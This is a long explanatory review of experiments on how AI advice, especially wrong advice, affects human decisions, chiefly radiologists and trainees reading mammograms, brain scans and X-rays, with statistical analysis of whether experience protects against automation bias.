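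Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since updated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. The update covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. Pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35), though only 54 experiments contributed to the second figure. People gained more from the AI where it was the stronger party, but the update does not link relative skill to the pairs' shortfall. The contrast between +0.46 and −0.54 therefore still rests on experiments from before mid-2023, most of which used older kinds of AI.

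### Different users, same assistant

Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, gave equally accurate advice to people of very different skill. The 58 participants were players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and judging whether the blood is flowing or stalled. After a practice round, each player judged 40 clips alone and later judged 40 with a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time. The researchers grouped the players by their scores on the clips they judged alone.

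| Group | Practice round, no AI | Alone | With AI | Share of wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 low performers | 53% | 51% | 67% | 64% |
| 33 mid performers | 68% | 68% | 74% | 40% |
| 9 high performers | 83% | 88% | 88% | 20% |

The low performers gained the most overall and accepted the most wrong advice. If the clips the AI got wrong were no harder than the others, the net loss was about 15 points for the low performers and about 8 points for each of the other two groups.

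Grouping the players by these same scores invites regression to the mean, since some of the high performers were lucky on those 40 clips and some of the low performers were unlucky. The practice scores were not used to form the groups, so using them as the baseline provides a check. The losses then become 17, 8 and 3 points. This estimate is rough, with only nine people in the top group, but it suggests that wrong advice did more harm to players whose accuracy was further below the AI's.

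The experiment also illustrates why relative expertise is not enough to predict how an AI's advice will affect people. The AI came in three versions, all 75 percent accurate. One version's errors were mostly missed stalls, another's were mostly false alarms, and the third made both errors equally often. Players working alone were better at recognising flowing vessels (75 percent) than stalled ones (57 percent). The version that mostly raised false alarms therefore caught many of the stalls they would have missed, and made most of its mistakes on the vessels they could judge best. With that version, mid performers improved from 70 to 80 percent. With each of the others, they improved by only about 4 points, which could have been chance. Each of these groups had eight to 13 players.

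### Checking an answer and producing one

An evaluator who knows less than the assistant may still be useful if checking an answer is easier than producing it. The evaluator needs a separate test that gives a clear result. For example, few people can find two factors of 8,633 in their heads, but anyone who is told "89 times 97" can multiply the numbers and confirm it. They could also reject 87 times 99, because the product is 20 too low.

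When an AI judges whether a hotel review is fake, the reader can check its verdict only by judging the same text themselves. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people working alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. If people had been much better at checking verdicts than at reaching them, they should have caught enough of the AI's errors to be more accurate than it was alone.

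The same experimenters also had people classify pictures of birds, using the same design and an equally accurate AI. People scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI, which means they were right on at least 17 of every 27 cases that the AI got wrong. But they could already classify the birds well, so their success doesn't show that checking was easier than answering.

The Stall Catchers players accepted 32 percent of the wrong advice from the version that raised false alarms and 52 percent from the version that missed stalls. Judging by their unaided scores, they would have misjudged roughly 25 percent of the false-alarm clips and 42 percent of the missed-stall clips without advice. On that estimate, the advice added 7 to 10 points of error, and most of the difference between the versions was not due to the advice. The rest may be because a false alarm shows players where to check.

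Even showing people a list that contains the right answer may not help them much. Shi and colleagues showed people up to three candidate answers from a language model, in random order and each with a short rationale. When the model's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11 percent of the people who chose from the list picked the right one on a test of detecting deception by AI models, and 16 percent did on a set of questions about values. Picking at random would have worked better. Outside research does not always help either. Participants in an experiment by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in an AI's answers after looking for evidence online, even when those answers were wrong.

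## Clinical studies in which less experienced readers were hurt more

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for recording how suspicious a breast image looks. The grade helps doctors decide whether a woman needs a biopsy, another scan soon, or only her next routine screening. Each mammogram came with a grade that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The inexperienced radiologists averaged 2.8 years of experience, the moderately experienced 5.4 and the very experienced 15.2, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

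| Experience | Accuracy, correct suggestion | Accuracy, wrong suggestion | Right-wrong gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misgraded over half of those mammograms. Dratsch expected wrong suggestions to sway the less experienced readers but was surprised that they also affected the most experienced, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

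Every reading came with a suggestion, so these gaps can't show how much accuracy each group lost compared with working alone. If the very experienced readers would have graded 75 percent of the 12 mammograms correctly on their own and the inexperienced readers 50 percent, both groups lost about 30 points. If both groups would have graded 80 percent correctly, the inexperienced readers lost 60 points and the very experienced readers lost 35.

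Dratsch and colleagues also calculated how strongly readers leaned towards suggestions that were too high. The inexperienced readers averaged 4.0 on this measure, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2. This measure, too, may include mammograms that inexperienced readers would have overrated anyway. The inexperienced readers were also less confident in their own grades.

### The same cases with right and wrong advice

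In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) showed the same cases with correct advice to some radiology residents and with wrong advice to others, so that the cases with correct advice were as hard as those with wrong advice. Ten of the 20 residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation.

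The residents read 15 invented cases, which ChatGPT had written and two radiologists had checked. Each case described the scans in words, without images, and gave an AI estimate of the cancer risk. In one version of the case, the estimate agreed with the radiologists' view, and in the other it differed from the first estimate by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case, then graded it and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

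The early-stage residents chose the right next step 77.3 percent of the time with a correct estimate and 45.3 percent with a wrong one. For the advanced residents, the figures were 90.7 and 89.3 percent.

Each group's gap is the help from correct estimates plus the harm from wrong ones. Nobody judged these cases without an estimate, so we don't know how much of the gap is help and how much is harm. For the advanced residents, the gap is only about one point, so wrong estimates lowered their accuracy by at most about one point, unless correct estimates made them worse. For the early-stage residents, the gap is 32 points. Half of that was harm if they would have got 61 percent right alone, but in principle all of it could have been help.

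The largest drop came in the cancer cases, where a wrong estimate made the tumour look less dangerous than it was. The early-stage residents chose the right next step in 23 of 25 judgments with a correct estimate and in 12 of 25 with a wrong one. The advanced residents chose it in 22 judgments with a correct estimate and in 24 with a wrong one.

The advanced residents also seem to have recognised the bad estimates. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence was 5 in correct estimates and 1 in wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 for the early-stage residents. Lack of knowledge was not the whole problem, because even when residents graded a case correctly despite a wrong estimate, they chose the next step that the estimate implied 19.4 percent of the time.

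The advanced residents were still trainees, yet they did far better under wrong advice than the radiologists in the mammography experiment who averaged 5.4 years of experience. The task probably explains much of the gap. The written cases stated what the scan showed, so nobody had to find or interpret anything on an image, and the wrong estimates were usually far off. An experienced reader can reject advice that conflicts with a plain description more easily than advice about an ambiguous shadow.

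### False alarms on brain scans

Unlike these two experiments, the aneurysm study included unaided readings. Kim and colleagues had three readers at each level of experience, and ten scans had a false outline around a harmless spot, so each group produced 30 pairs of readings of these spots.

| Readers | Rated "certainly not present", alone → with AI (of 30) | Recommended a follow-up scan, alone → with AI (of 30) |
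|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 → 7 | 10 → 22 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 → 14 | 11 → 12 |
| Very experienced | 19 → 19 | 11 → 9 |

Without AI, the three groups performed almost equally on these spots. The residents dismissed them as confidently as the neuroradiologists did and recommended follow-up about as often. Unaided skill on these findings therefore can't explain why the groups ended up so far apart, and the remaining explanation is that they differed in how susceptible they were to the outlines. The outlines also swayed readers who had been sure, since most of the ratings that rose with AI had been at "certainly not present" without it.

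The neuroradiologists read faster with the software, averaging 118 seconds per scan compared with 154 seconds without it, so working more slowly does not explain how they resisted the false outlines. The other two groups also read faster with the software.

Kim and colleagues counted "likely not present" as a correct dismissal, so a less confident rating was not always an error. The residents' specificity (the share of patients without an aneurysm whom they correctly cleared) fell from 0.81 to 0.66, a drop that chance could explain (*p* = 0.20), while that of the other groups rose slightly. The evidence of harm is firmer for the residents' recommendations. They recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with the false outlines and nine times without them, but a catheter angiogram, the invasive test, only once in each condition. The false outlines mostly led them to recommend extra scans, which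 cost money and worry patients but don't carry the risks of a catheter.

The residents also gained the most from the software. Their sensitivity, the share of real aneurysms they found, rose from 0.69 to 1.00. The scans contained 12 aneurysms, so the three residents together went from 25 of 36 possible detections to all 36. The neuroradiologists had found 34 without the software.

Whether the software helps residents overall depends on how many false alarms it raises. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, it flagged 19 real aneurysms and raised 98 false alarms. If residents reacted to each flag as they did in this experiment, they would find about six more aneurysms and recommend about 39 more MRI scans for people without an aneurysm. These numbers are only a rough guide, because residents who saw about five false alarms for every real aneurysm might soon learn to distrust the software's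 outlines.

The study's weakness is its small size. Kim and colleagues tested the change within each group but not whether the changes differed between groups, and with three readers per group such a test would be weak. Even if the software had swayed every resident more than every neuroradiologist, that split would arise by chance one time in 20. The lack of any drop among the neuroradiologists is also weak evidence, because if one of the three had reacted like the average resident, their total would have fallen from 19 to 15, about the same drop as among the moderately experienced readers.

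Experienced readers may also be less resistant to wrong advice at work than they were in the experiment. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up on a flagged finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm.

### Advice before or after a first impression

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a similar experiment with mammograms, led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan. Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms alone, then with an AI's recommendations, then also with heatmaps showing which areas of the image the AI had relied on. At least a month passed between sessions. The researchers shifted 30 percent of the recommendations by one category, making them wrong but plausible.

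When the radiologists saw the wrong advice before forming a view, the least experienced pair followed it in 41.7 percent of cases and the most experienced pair in 30.0 percent. When they recorded a first impression before seeing the wrong advice, the least experienced pair gave up a correct impression in 38.3 percent of cases and the most experienced pair in 28.3 percent.

This second comparison comes close to measuring net loss. The experts' smaller loss is notable because experts normally have more correct answers to lose. But each pair judged 60 such cases, and the pairs differed by six decisions, which could easily reflect one person's habits.

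The heatmaps appeared to help the two least experienced readers most. When wrong advice came first, those two followed it in 20.0 percent of cases with heatmaps, while the most experienced still followed it in about one case in six. Because the heatmap session came last, part of the improvement may be due to practice with the system.

In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, once alone and once with AI advice. Those with more professional experience, and those with more confidence in their own ability, relied on the advice less. They may have been more reluctant to take advice in general, rather than better at spotting bad advice. Wrong advice overturned correct judgments at a rate of 7 percent. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but appeared to make the resulting errors worse.

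### Students and trainees compared with qualified staff

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-rays, and some also interpret them. Each participant looked for abnormalities in three examinations of an arm or hand, drawn at random from a pool of 21. They first judged the images without AI help, then saw a heatmap, and finally saw the AI's verdict and its confidence as a percentage. The researchers chose an AI that had performed well in the laboratory but poorly on these hospital images, where it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

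When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points, from 59.0 to 49.4 percent, while the qualified radiographers' accuracy fell by 4.3 points, from 68.6 to 64.3 percent. Rainey and colleagues report a loss of 4.8 points for all participants together. The students also gained less when the AI was right. Their accuracy rose by 13.0 points, compared with 14.7 for the qualified radiographers.

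The difference between the groups is less certain than the published percentages make it look, because those percentages are averages that give each examination equal weight, however few people judged it. When each decision is weighted equally instead, the students went from 81 correct out of 146 to 26 out of 53, a loss of 6.4 percentage points, and the qualified radiographers went from 66 out of 109 to 22 out of 39, a loss of 4.1. The gap between the two losses shrinks from about five points to about two.

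Participants initially judged each image separately but gave their final answer after seeing the whole examination. The additional images may have improved the final answers and so hidden part of the harm in both groups. Viewing conditions were also poor, with 43 percent of participants using a mobile phone. Working alone, the students were right about half the time across all the examinations, as they would have been by guessing.

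The evidence that students changed their minds more often is stronger. They said the AI's verdict had changed their diagnosis in 32.7 percent of responses, compared with 19.3 percent for the qualified radiographers, a statistically significant difference. These figures include changes in both directions. The students did not gain more from correct verdicts, so changing their diagnoses more often seems to have helped them little.

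Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, report a much larger gap. Eleven clinicians who had completed their medical training and ten who had not each read the records of four children and decided whether to refer them for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, software underlined behaviours relevant to autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, the trainees were never right, while the trained clinicians were right 66.7 percent of the time. Without the software, the two groups were about equally accurate across all cases, at 65 and 68 percent.

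The zero percent figure is based on four decisions and the 66.7 percent figure on six. Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples, gives a *p*-value of about 0.08 for this difference, so chance is a reasonable explanation. Leroy and colleagues report a statistically significant interaction between training and the correctness of the software, but that result also depends on the cases with correct suggestions, where the trainees did slightly better than the trained clinicians (11 right out of 16, against nine).

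The software made wrong suggestions for only two of the children's records, and in one of those the researchers had failed to remove a sentence stating that the child, whom they called River, had autism. The software suggested that River did not have autism, and both trainees who saw its suggestion got the case wrong. Of the four trainees who read the record without the software, three got it right. That pattern suggests the software misled the trainees, but two of the four trained clinicians who saw the wrong suggestion got the case right, and neither of the two who worked without the software did. With so few people, and different people in each condition, the results for one child are weak evidence either way.

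### Cancers that the AI missed

Most of the evidence that experts resist wrong advice comes from false alarms. The aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues did not test how readers behave when the software misses an aneurysm. Many of the readers assumed that the software's makers had tuned it to catch nearly every aneurysm, and worried little about what it might miss.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how an AI's missed cancers and false alarms affected ten readers from the British breast screening programme. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised false alarms in another 14. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes.

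On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent when they read alone to 39 percent with the AI. They also examined these images slightly less actively with the AI, making 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second instead of 0.47.

On the false alarms, the readers did better with the AI than without it, and their median specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which covers the study's publication in *Radiology* in July 2026, shows one such case. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area on a normal mammogram when they worked alone. Only two did so with the AI, although it had placed three false marks on the images. The marks' low suspicion scores, 10 to 35 percent, may have reassured the readers.

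Some of the 32-point loss could reflect a general change in the readers' caution, because the reading with AI always came second. If they had become more reluctant to call women back by then, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, whatever the AI marked.

Taib and colleagues report results for all ten readers together, not by experience level, so their study can't show whether less experienced readers would have been hurt more. It does suggest that long experience gives little protection when the AI fails to flag a cancer. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an editorial on the study, drew the same contrast between the two kinds of error. The readers knew mammograms well but had limited experience of reading them with AI.

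This contrast makes sense if experts resist wrong advice mainly by checking it, because when the AI misses a cancer, it marks no spot for them to check. The written breast-imaging cases also fit this explanation. Advanced residents were not swayed when the AI rated a cancer as low-risk, but in those cases the written description already included what the scan showed.

### How much the results add up to

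In every one of these experiments that compared experience levels, the less experienced group did worse when the AI was wrong. This pattern is less likely to be an accident of one task because it appears across mammograms, brain scans, X-rays and clinical notes. The aneurysm study gives the clearest evidence that susceptibility itself differs, because its groups started at the same skill level. The mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues has more readers but can't separate susceptibility from skill.

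The size of the difference remains very uncertain, largely because so few experts took part. The most experienced groups were three neuroradiologists in Kim's study and two breast radiologists in Pesapane's. In the autism study, six fully trained clinicians faced a wrong suggestion. Rainey and colleagues recruited 40 qualified radiographers, who gave only 39 final answers on examinations that the AI got wrong. The ten advanced residents who read the written breast-imaging cases had not yet finished their training. According to Sánchez, the wider evidence that relying on AI can impair clinicians' performance comes from single studies or weak designs and can't establish how large the effects are either.

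The pattern is not universal either. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, another mammography experiment, found no significant difference in diagnostic error between readers with more and less experience of the task.

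## Clinical studies in which experience did not protect

A larger study had different results. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients with and without an AI's help. The radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that each of 15 possible findings was present, such as a broken rib or fluid around the lungs. When aided, they also saw the AI's probabilities. On its own, this AI had performed about as well as board-certified radiologists.

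Of the radiologists, 107 read 30 cases with the AI and 30 others without it. The remaining 33 read the same 60 cases both with and without it, with two-week breaks between sessions. Five chest specialists also rated each case, and their average probability served as the right answer. A radiologist's error was the difference between their own probability and that average. The effect of the AI was the unaided error minus the aided error, so a positive number means the AI helped.

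The AI helped some radiologists and hurt others, with individual effects ranging from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4 after correction for chance variation. These effects look small partly because many of the findings are rare, and radiologists seldom make mistakes when a rare finding is absent.

Yu and colleagues then tested whether having more than six years of experience, specializing in chest radiology, or having used AI tools before predicted how much a radiologist gained from the AI. None of these traits made a significant difference overall. When they used all three together to separate radiologists expected to gain less from those expected to gain more, the two groups gained almost the same amount, 0.09 and 0.07 points respectively. The radiologists did differ in how much the AI helped them, since sorting them by their actual gains gave two groups 0.83 points apart. The estimates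 of 0.09 and 0.07 are each uncertain by about 0.3 points, so experience could still matter a little.

### Regression to the mean

Years in practice are an indirect measure of skill, so Yu and colleagues also tested whether a radiologist's unaided error predicted the effect of the AI. When they measured both on the same cases, they found a spurious relation in which each additional point of unaided error went with an additional 0.357 points of benefit. Weak readers appeared to gain the most, while strong readers appeared to gain little or even lose. The relation came from regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary result to follow an unusually good or bad one.

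Suppose two radiologists are equally skilled, each with a true average error of 10 points, and the AI has no effect on either. By chance, one has an error of 13 on the unaided cases and the other has an error of 7. Their luck doesn't carry over to the aided cases, where both have an error of about 10. The AI then appears to have helped the first radiologist by about 3 points and harmed the second by the same amount.

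Measured unaided error is true error plus luck. The measured effect of the AI is that same unaided error minus the aided error, so the same luck enters both quantities and makes them rise and fall together. If the AI helps everyone equally, a regression of the effect on unaided error should have a slope of zero. Instead, the slope will be

variance due to luck ÷ total variance in measured unaided error

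If luck accounts for a third of the variance between radiologists, the slope is 0.33, about the size of the spurious coefficient.

The remedy is split sampling, which measures skill and the effect of the AI on separate cases. Yu and colleagues set aside one unaided case and measured the radiologist's skill as the average error on all the other unaided cases. They then measured the effect of the AI as the unaided error on the set-aside case minus the radiologist's aided error, and repeated both steps with each case in turn. A lucky answer on the set-aside case now changes the measured effect but not the measured skill, so luck no longer links the two. Luck in the skill measure still flattens the slope, so they divided the slope by the share of the variance in measured skill that reflected real differences between radiologists.

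Readers' unaided error no longer significantly predicted the effect of the AI when the two were measured on separate cases. When both were measured on the same cases, the AI had appeared to make the readers with the smallest unaided errors worse by 1.1 points. On separate cases, the loss was 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. Readers with smaller errors alone also tended to have smaller errors with the AI.

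The same illusion can arise whenever researchers rank people by their unaided scores and then measure how far those scores change, as in the Stall Catchers experiment. It makes skilled readers look more vulnerable to bad advice than they are.

### What an average effect can hide

Yu and colleagues do not report whether experience protected radiologists when the AI was wrong. They tested whether the AI's average effect over all cases varied with experience, and whether its effect over all radiologists varied with its accuracy, but they did not test the two together. Across all radiologists, the AI reduced error by 0.7 points when its probability was within 20 points of the specialists' average, and increased error by 16.8 points when its probability was more than 80 points off.

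Two groups can have the same average effect and still differ greatly in how much wrong advice harms them. Suppose an AI is right on 90 percent of cases. Novices gain 4 points of accuracy when it is right and lose 30 when it is wrong, for an average gain of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 30 = 0.6 points. Experts gain 1 point when it is right and lose 3 when it is wrong, which also averages 0.6 points, although wrong advice lowers the novices' accuracy ten times as much. In the real data, the AI was more than 80 points off in only 371 judgments and within 20 points in 176,130, so the worst advice barely affects the averages.

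The effect of the AI's errors also depended on their direction. Probabilities that were clearly too high made the radiologists less accurate, but moderately low ones made them more accurate on average. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from this. The errors were the AI's actual mistakes, so they may have been concentrated in particular kinds of cases.

### Skilled readers and difficult cancers

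Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, concluded that an older detection aid, which marked suspicious spots on mammograms, had hindered the best readers. They reanalysed a trial in which 50 professionals, most of them radiologists, read 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, once with the aid and once without. The original researchers had found no significant effect on accuracy and no evidence that the aid affected able and less able readers differently.

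Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that opposite effects had cancelled out. They rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the aid. They rated each reader by the share of cancers the reader caught minus the share of normal mammograms the reader wrongly flagged, again without the aid. A reader who flags mammograms at random scores about 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The researchers then modelled how the chance of catching a cancer depended on both ratings.

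Among the 44 less discriminating readers, the aid raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. Among the six most discriminating readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 percentage points. The software had correctly marked only four of those 15 cancers, so readers who took the absence of a mark as reassurance would have missed more of them.

Skilled readers may have lost more partly because they had more correct answers to lose. Without the aid, the top six readers caught 40 percent of the harder cancers and the others caught 29 percent. With it, the top six lost a net 36 percent or so of their correct detections. If the other 44 had lost the same share, their sensitivity would have fallen by only about 10.5 points. Povyakalo and colleagues do not report the actual change in those readers' sensitivity on the harder cancers.

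Regression to the mean could also explain much of the loss. The same unaided readings determined which readers were in the top six, which cancers counted as hard, and the baseline for the loss. If the top six were no better than their colleagues at the harder cancers, and had caught 40 percent of them by luck, their sensitivity would have dropped by 11 points on a second reading without the aid. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that regression to the mean did not distort their results much, because readers' ratings had no significant correlation with their sensitivity. But the *p*-value was 0.08, which is a weak reason to assume there was no correlation.

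The researchers also chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing where the effects appeared, which tends to make effects look larger and more certain than they are. The loss comes to about 13 detections in 89 readings by six people. When they separated the cancers that the software had marked correctly from those it hadn't, they found no significant effect on either set, so it is unclear whether wrong output caused the loss. They describe their analysis as exploratory, and it is a good reason to look for such losses in new data but weak evidence that skilled readers are harmed more.

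### Radiologists and other physicians

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 internal or emergency medicine physicians. Participants received eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Two of the suggestions were wrong, and the researchers varied at random which two. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that they came from an AI and others that they came from an experienced radiologist. This label had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy.

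The right-wrong gap was 40.1 points for the radiologists and 37.5 points for the other physicians, so by this measure, specialist training gave no protection. But 42 percent of the other physicians accepted both wrong suggestions and 17 percent rejected both. Among the radiologists, 28 percent accepted both and 28 percent rejected both.

These results are compatible because the radiologists were 12 to 15 points more accurate with either kind of advice, which left the gap between correct and wrong suggestions about the same for both groups. The shares imply that when the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists were right about 50 percent of the time and the other physicians about 38 percent. Adding each group's gap gives about 90 and 75 percent when the suggestion was correct. Nobody read the X-rays without advice, so the radiologists may have rejected more wrong suggestions because they were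 more skilled, less susceptible, or both. The scoring was also generous, since physicians who rejected a wrong suggestion got credit even if they proposed another wrong diagnosis.

Gaube and colleagues labelled physicians "susceptible" if they accepted both wrong suggestions. Neither years of practice nor any other measured trait predicted which physicians were susceptible. Chance may be the reason, because each physician saw only two wrong suggestions. If every radiologist accepted a wrong suggestion half the time, 25 percent would accept both, and 28 percent actually did. For the other physicians, the same calculation gives 39 percent, and the actual figure was 42 percent. Many "susceptible" physicians may therefore have been no more susceptible than their colleagues.

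*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a follow-up experiment that used the same X-rays but only correct suggestions, so it can't show how physicians cope with wrong ones. Adding arrows that pointed to the relevant part of the image raised accuracy by 5.7 points among 117 internal and emergency physicians and by 3.4 points among 106 radiologists. Only the larger increase was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the groups differed, and the radiologists had little room to improve. The researchers assume that these physicians would have followed wrong suggestions too, because they were about as accurate with correct ones as the participants in the 2021 experiment.

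### Experts who follow AI less

Some experts may resist wrong advice only because they resist advice in general, though the evidence that experts follow AI advice less often is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, includes ten on how expertise affects what clinicians do with AI advice. In five of them, experts followed the AI less often than non-experts, and the other five showed no clear relation. The review's 2025 preprint (Jackson and colleagues) included 11 such studies, of which four found that experts followed the AI less often and seven showed no clear relation.

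Following an AI less often is also different from following its wrong advice less often. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which experts were less likely to follow wrong advice, but in one of them, the 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, the radiologists' right-wrong gap was no smaller than the other physicians'. The review also excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, and so left out most of the experiments that support a protective effect of experience, including those by Dratsch and colleagues (27 readers) and Kim and colleagues (nine readers).

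The Barrett's oesophagus experiment shows that expert caution can have drawbacks. Roser and colleagues compared four experts with 18 other endoscopists, and their published counts allow readers to measure the help and harm from the AI's advice separately.

| | 18 non-experts | 4 experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-wrong cases, accuracy alone → aided | 46% → 37% | 43% → 33% |
| Switch rate | 29% (15 of 52) | 28% (5 of 18) |
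| AI-right cases, accuracy alone → aided | 71% → 81% | 76% → 81% |
| Wrong answers kept despite correct advice | 62% (113 of 183) | 72% (41 of 57) |

After wrong advice, the experts gave up correct answers as often as the others did, and accuracy fell by about 10 points in both groups. Correct advice raised the experts' accuracy by only 5 points, compared with 10 for the others. The experts made fewer errors to begin with, and they more often kept a wrong answer when the AI was right, though this last difference could be due to chance.

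Roser and colleagues emphasise a different comparison. Among decisions that changed when the AI was right, the experts' changes were more often from right to wrong than the others' (*p* = 0.042). The researchers suggest that experts are averse to algorithms. But the result rests on only 11 changes from right to wrong, five by experts and six by the others. In these cases the AI had agreed with the endoscopist's original answer, so some endoscopists may have been reconsidering the video rather than reacting to the AI.

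In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors of otology (ear medicine) were also more reluctant than residents to change their minds. When the AI's diagnosis differed from their own, the professors accepted it in 66 percent of cases, compared with 84 percent for senior residents and 80 percent for junior residents. The professors reached the correct diagnosis after 11 of their 26 rejections, the senior residents after 14 of 30 and the junior residents after 8 of 48. When they rejected the AI's diagnosis, the professors were therefore right much more often than the junior residents, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

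### Reconciling the clinical results

Much of the apparent conflict may come from measuring different outcomes, though this has not been tested. The experiments that favour experience measured accuracy when the AI was wrong, while Yu and colleagues compared experience groups on the effect of the AI over all cases. Experience could protect radiologists from wrong advice without changing the AI's average effect. Researchers can request the data that Yu and colleagues used and check whether experienced radiologists lost less accuracy when the AI was far off, although such cases are few.

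The studies also differ in the range of skill they cover. Rainey and colleagues compared students with qualified radiographers, and Dusunceli Atman and colleagues compared early-stage residents with residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation. Yu and colleagues divided radiologists at six years of experience, and the experts in the Barrett's experiment averaged 15 years of clinical practice, compared with 10 for the others. If protection comes mostly from early training in the specific task, the last two comparisons would not show it. This is conjecture, and the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues counts against it, because only the most experienced radiologists did much better than the others when the advice was wrong.

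Seniority and measured skill may also have different effects. Yu and colleagues tested both, measuring skill on separate cases, and neither predicted the average effect of the AI. Most other researchers use seniority as a stand-in for skill and define it inconsistently. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on detecting lung nodules, could not reliably compare junior with senior readers because the studies defined "junior" in different ways and only one reported separate results for senior readers.

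Skill alone can't explain Kim and colleagues' aneurysm results either, because their groups performed about equally without the software. Senior readers may have been more confident, or may have known better how such software fails, but the experiment can't separate the two. Yu and colleagues found that previous use of AI tools did not predict the average effect, which is limited evidence against familiarity as the explanation.

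The results of Taib and colleagues suggested that experts resist false alarms but not missed findings. The losses that Povyakalo and colleagues found fit this explanation, because they occurred on cancers that the software had mostly failed to mark. Other results fit less well. Roser and colleagues observed over-reliance on both false alarms and misses, with no significant difference between experts and others. In the chest X-ray data, probabilities that were too high did more harm than ones that were too low. A proper test of this explanation would expose novices and experts to both kinds of error on real images.

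The way researchers introduced the AI may also matter. Dratsch and colleagues began with correct examples to build trust, as did Kim and colleagues. Yu and colleagues' participants learned how well the AI performed and practised with sample predictions before they started. No one has tested whether this difference affects novices more than experts.

Chance could also have produced some of the results on both sides, since the top groups in the studies by Kim, Roser, Povyakalo and their colleagues had only three to six people. The larger studies, by Yu and colleagues and by Gaube and colleagues, give less evidence that experience protects, but neither team reported net loss by level of experience on cases where the AI was wrong. A small study may also be more likely to be published if it finds a striking difference between novices and experts, though this too is conjecture. A decisive experiment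 would need many readers at each level of experience to judge the same cases, all with wrong AI advice, both with and without seeing that advice. It would also need separate cases to measure the readers' skill.

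## When following wrong advice is the rational policy

A reader who follows an AI's wrong suggestion has made an error but hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. Even someone who makes the best possible use of a very accurate assistant will follow it in some of the cases it gets wrong. Less skilled people may have good reason to follow it in more of those cases, which could produce the clinical pattern without any automation bias.

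### When to override a more accurate assistant

Suppose an assistant answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90 percent of the time. The correct answer is yes in half the cases, and the assistant and the evaluator are each as accurate on those cases as on the rest. Their errors are independent, so the evaluator is as likely to be right when the assistant is wrong as when it is right. Let *h* be the probability that the evaluator's own answer is right.

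If the two agree, there is nothing to decide. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chances of the two possibilities are

assistant right, evaluator wrong: 0.9 × (1 − *h*)

evaluator right, assistant wrong: 0.1 × *h*

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the assistant is right, given that they disagree, is

0.9 × (1 − *h*) ÷ [0.9 × (1 − *h*) + 0.1 × *h*]

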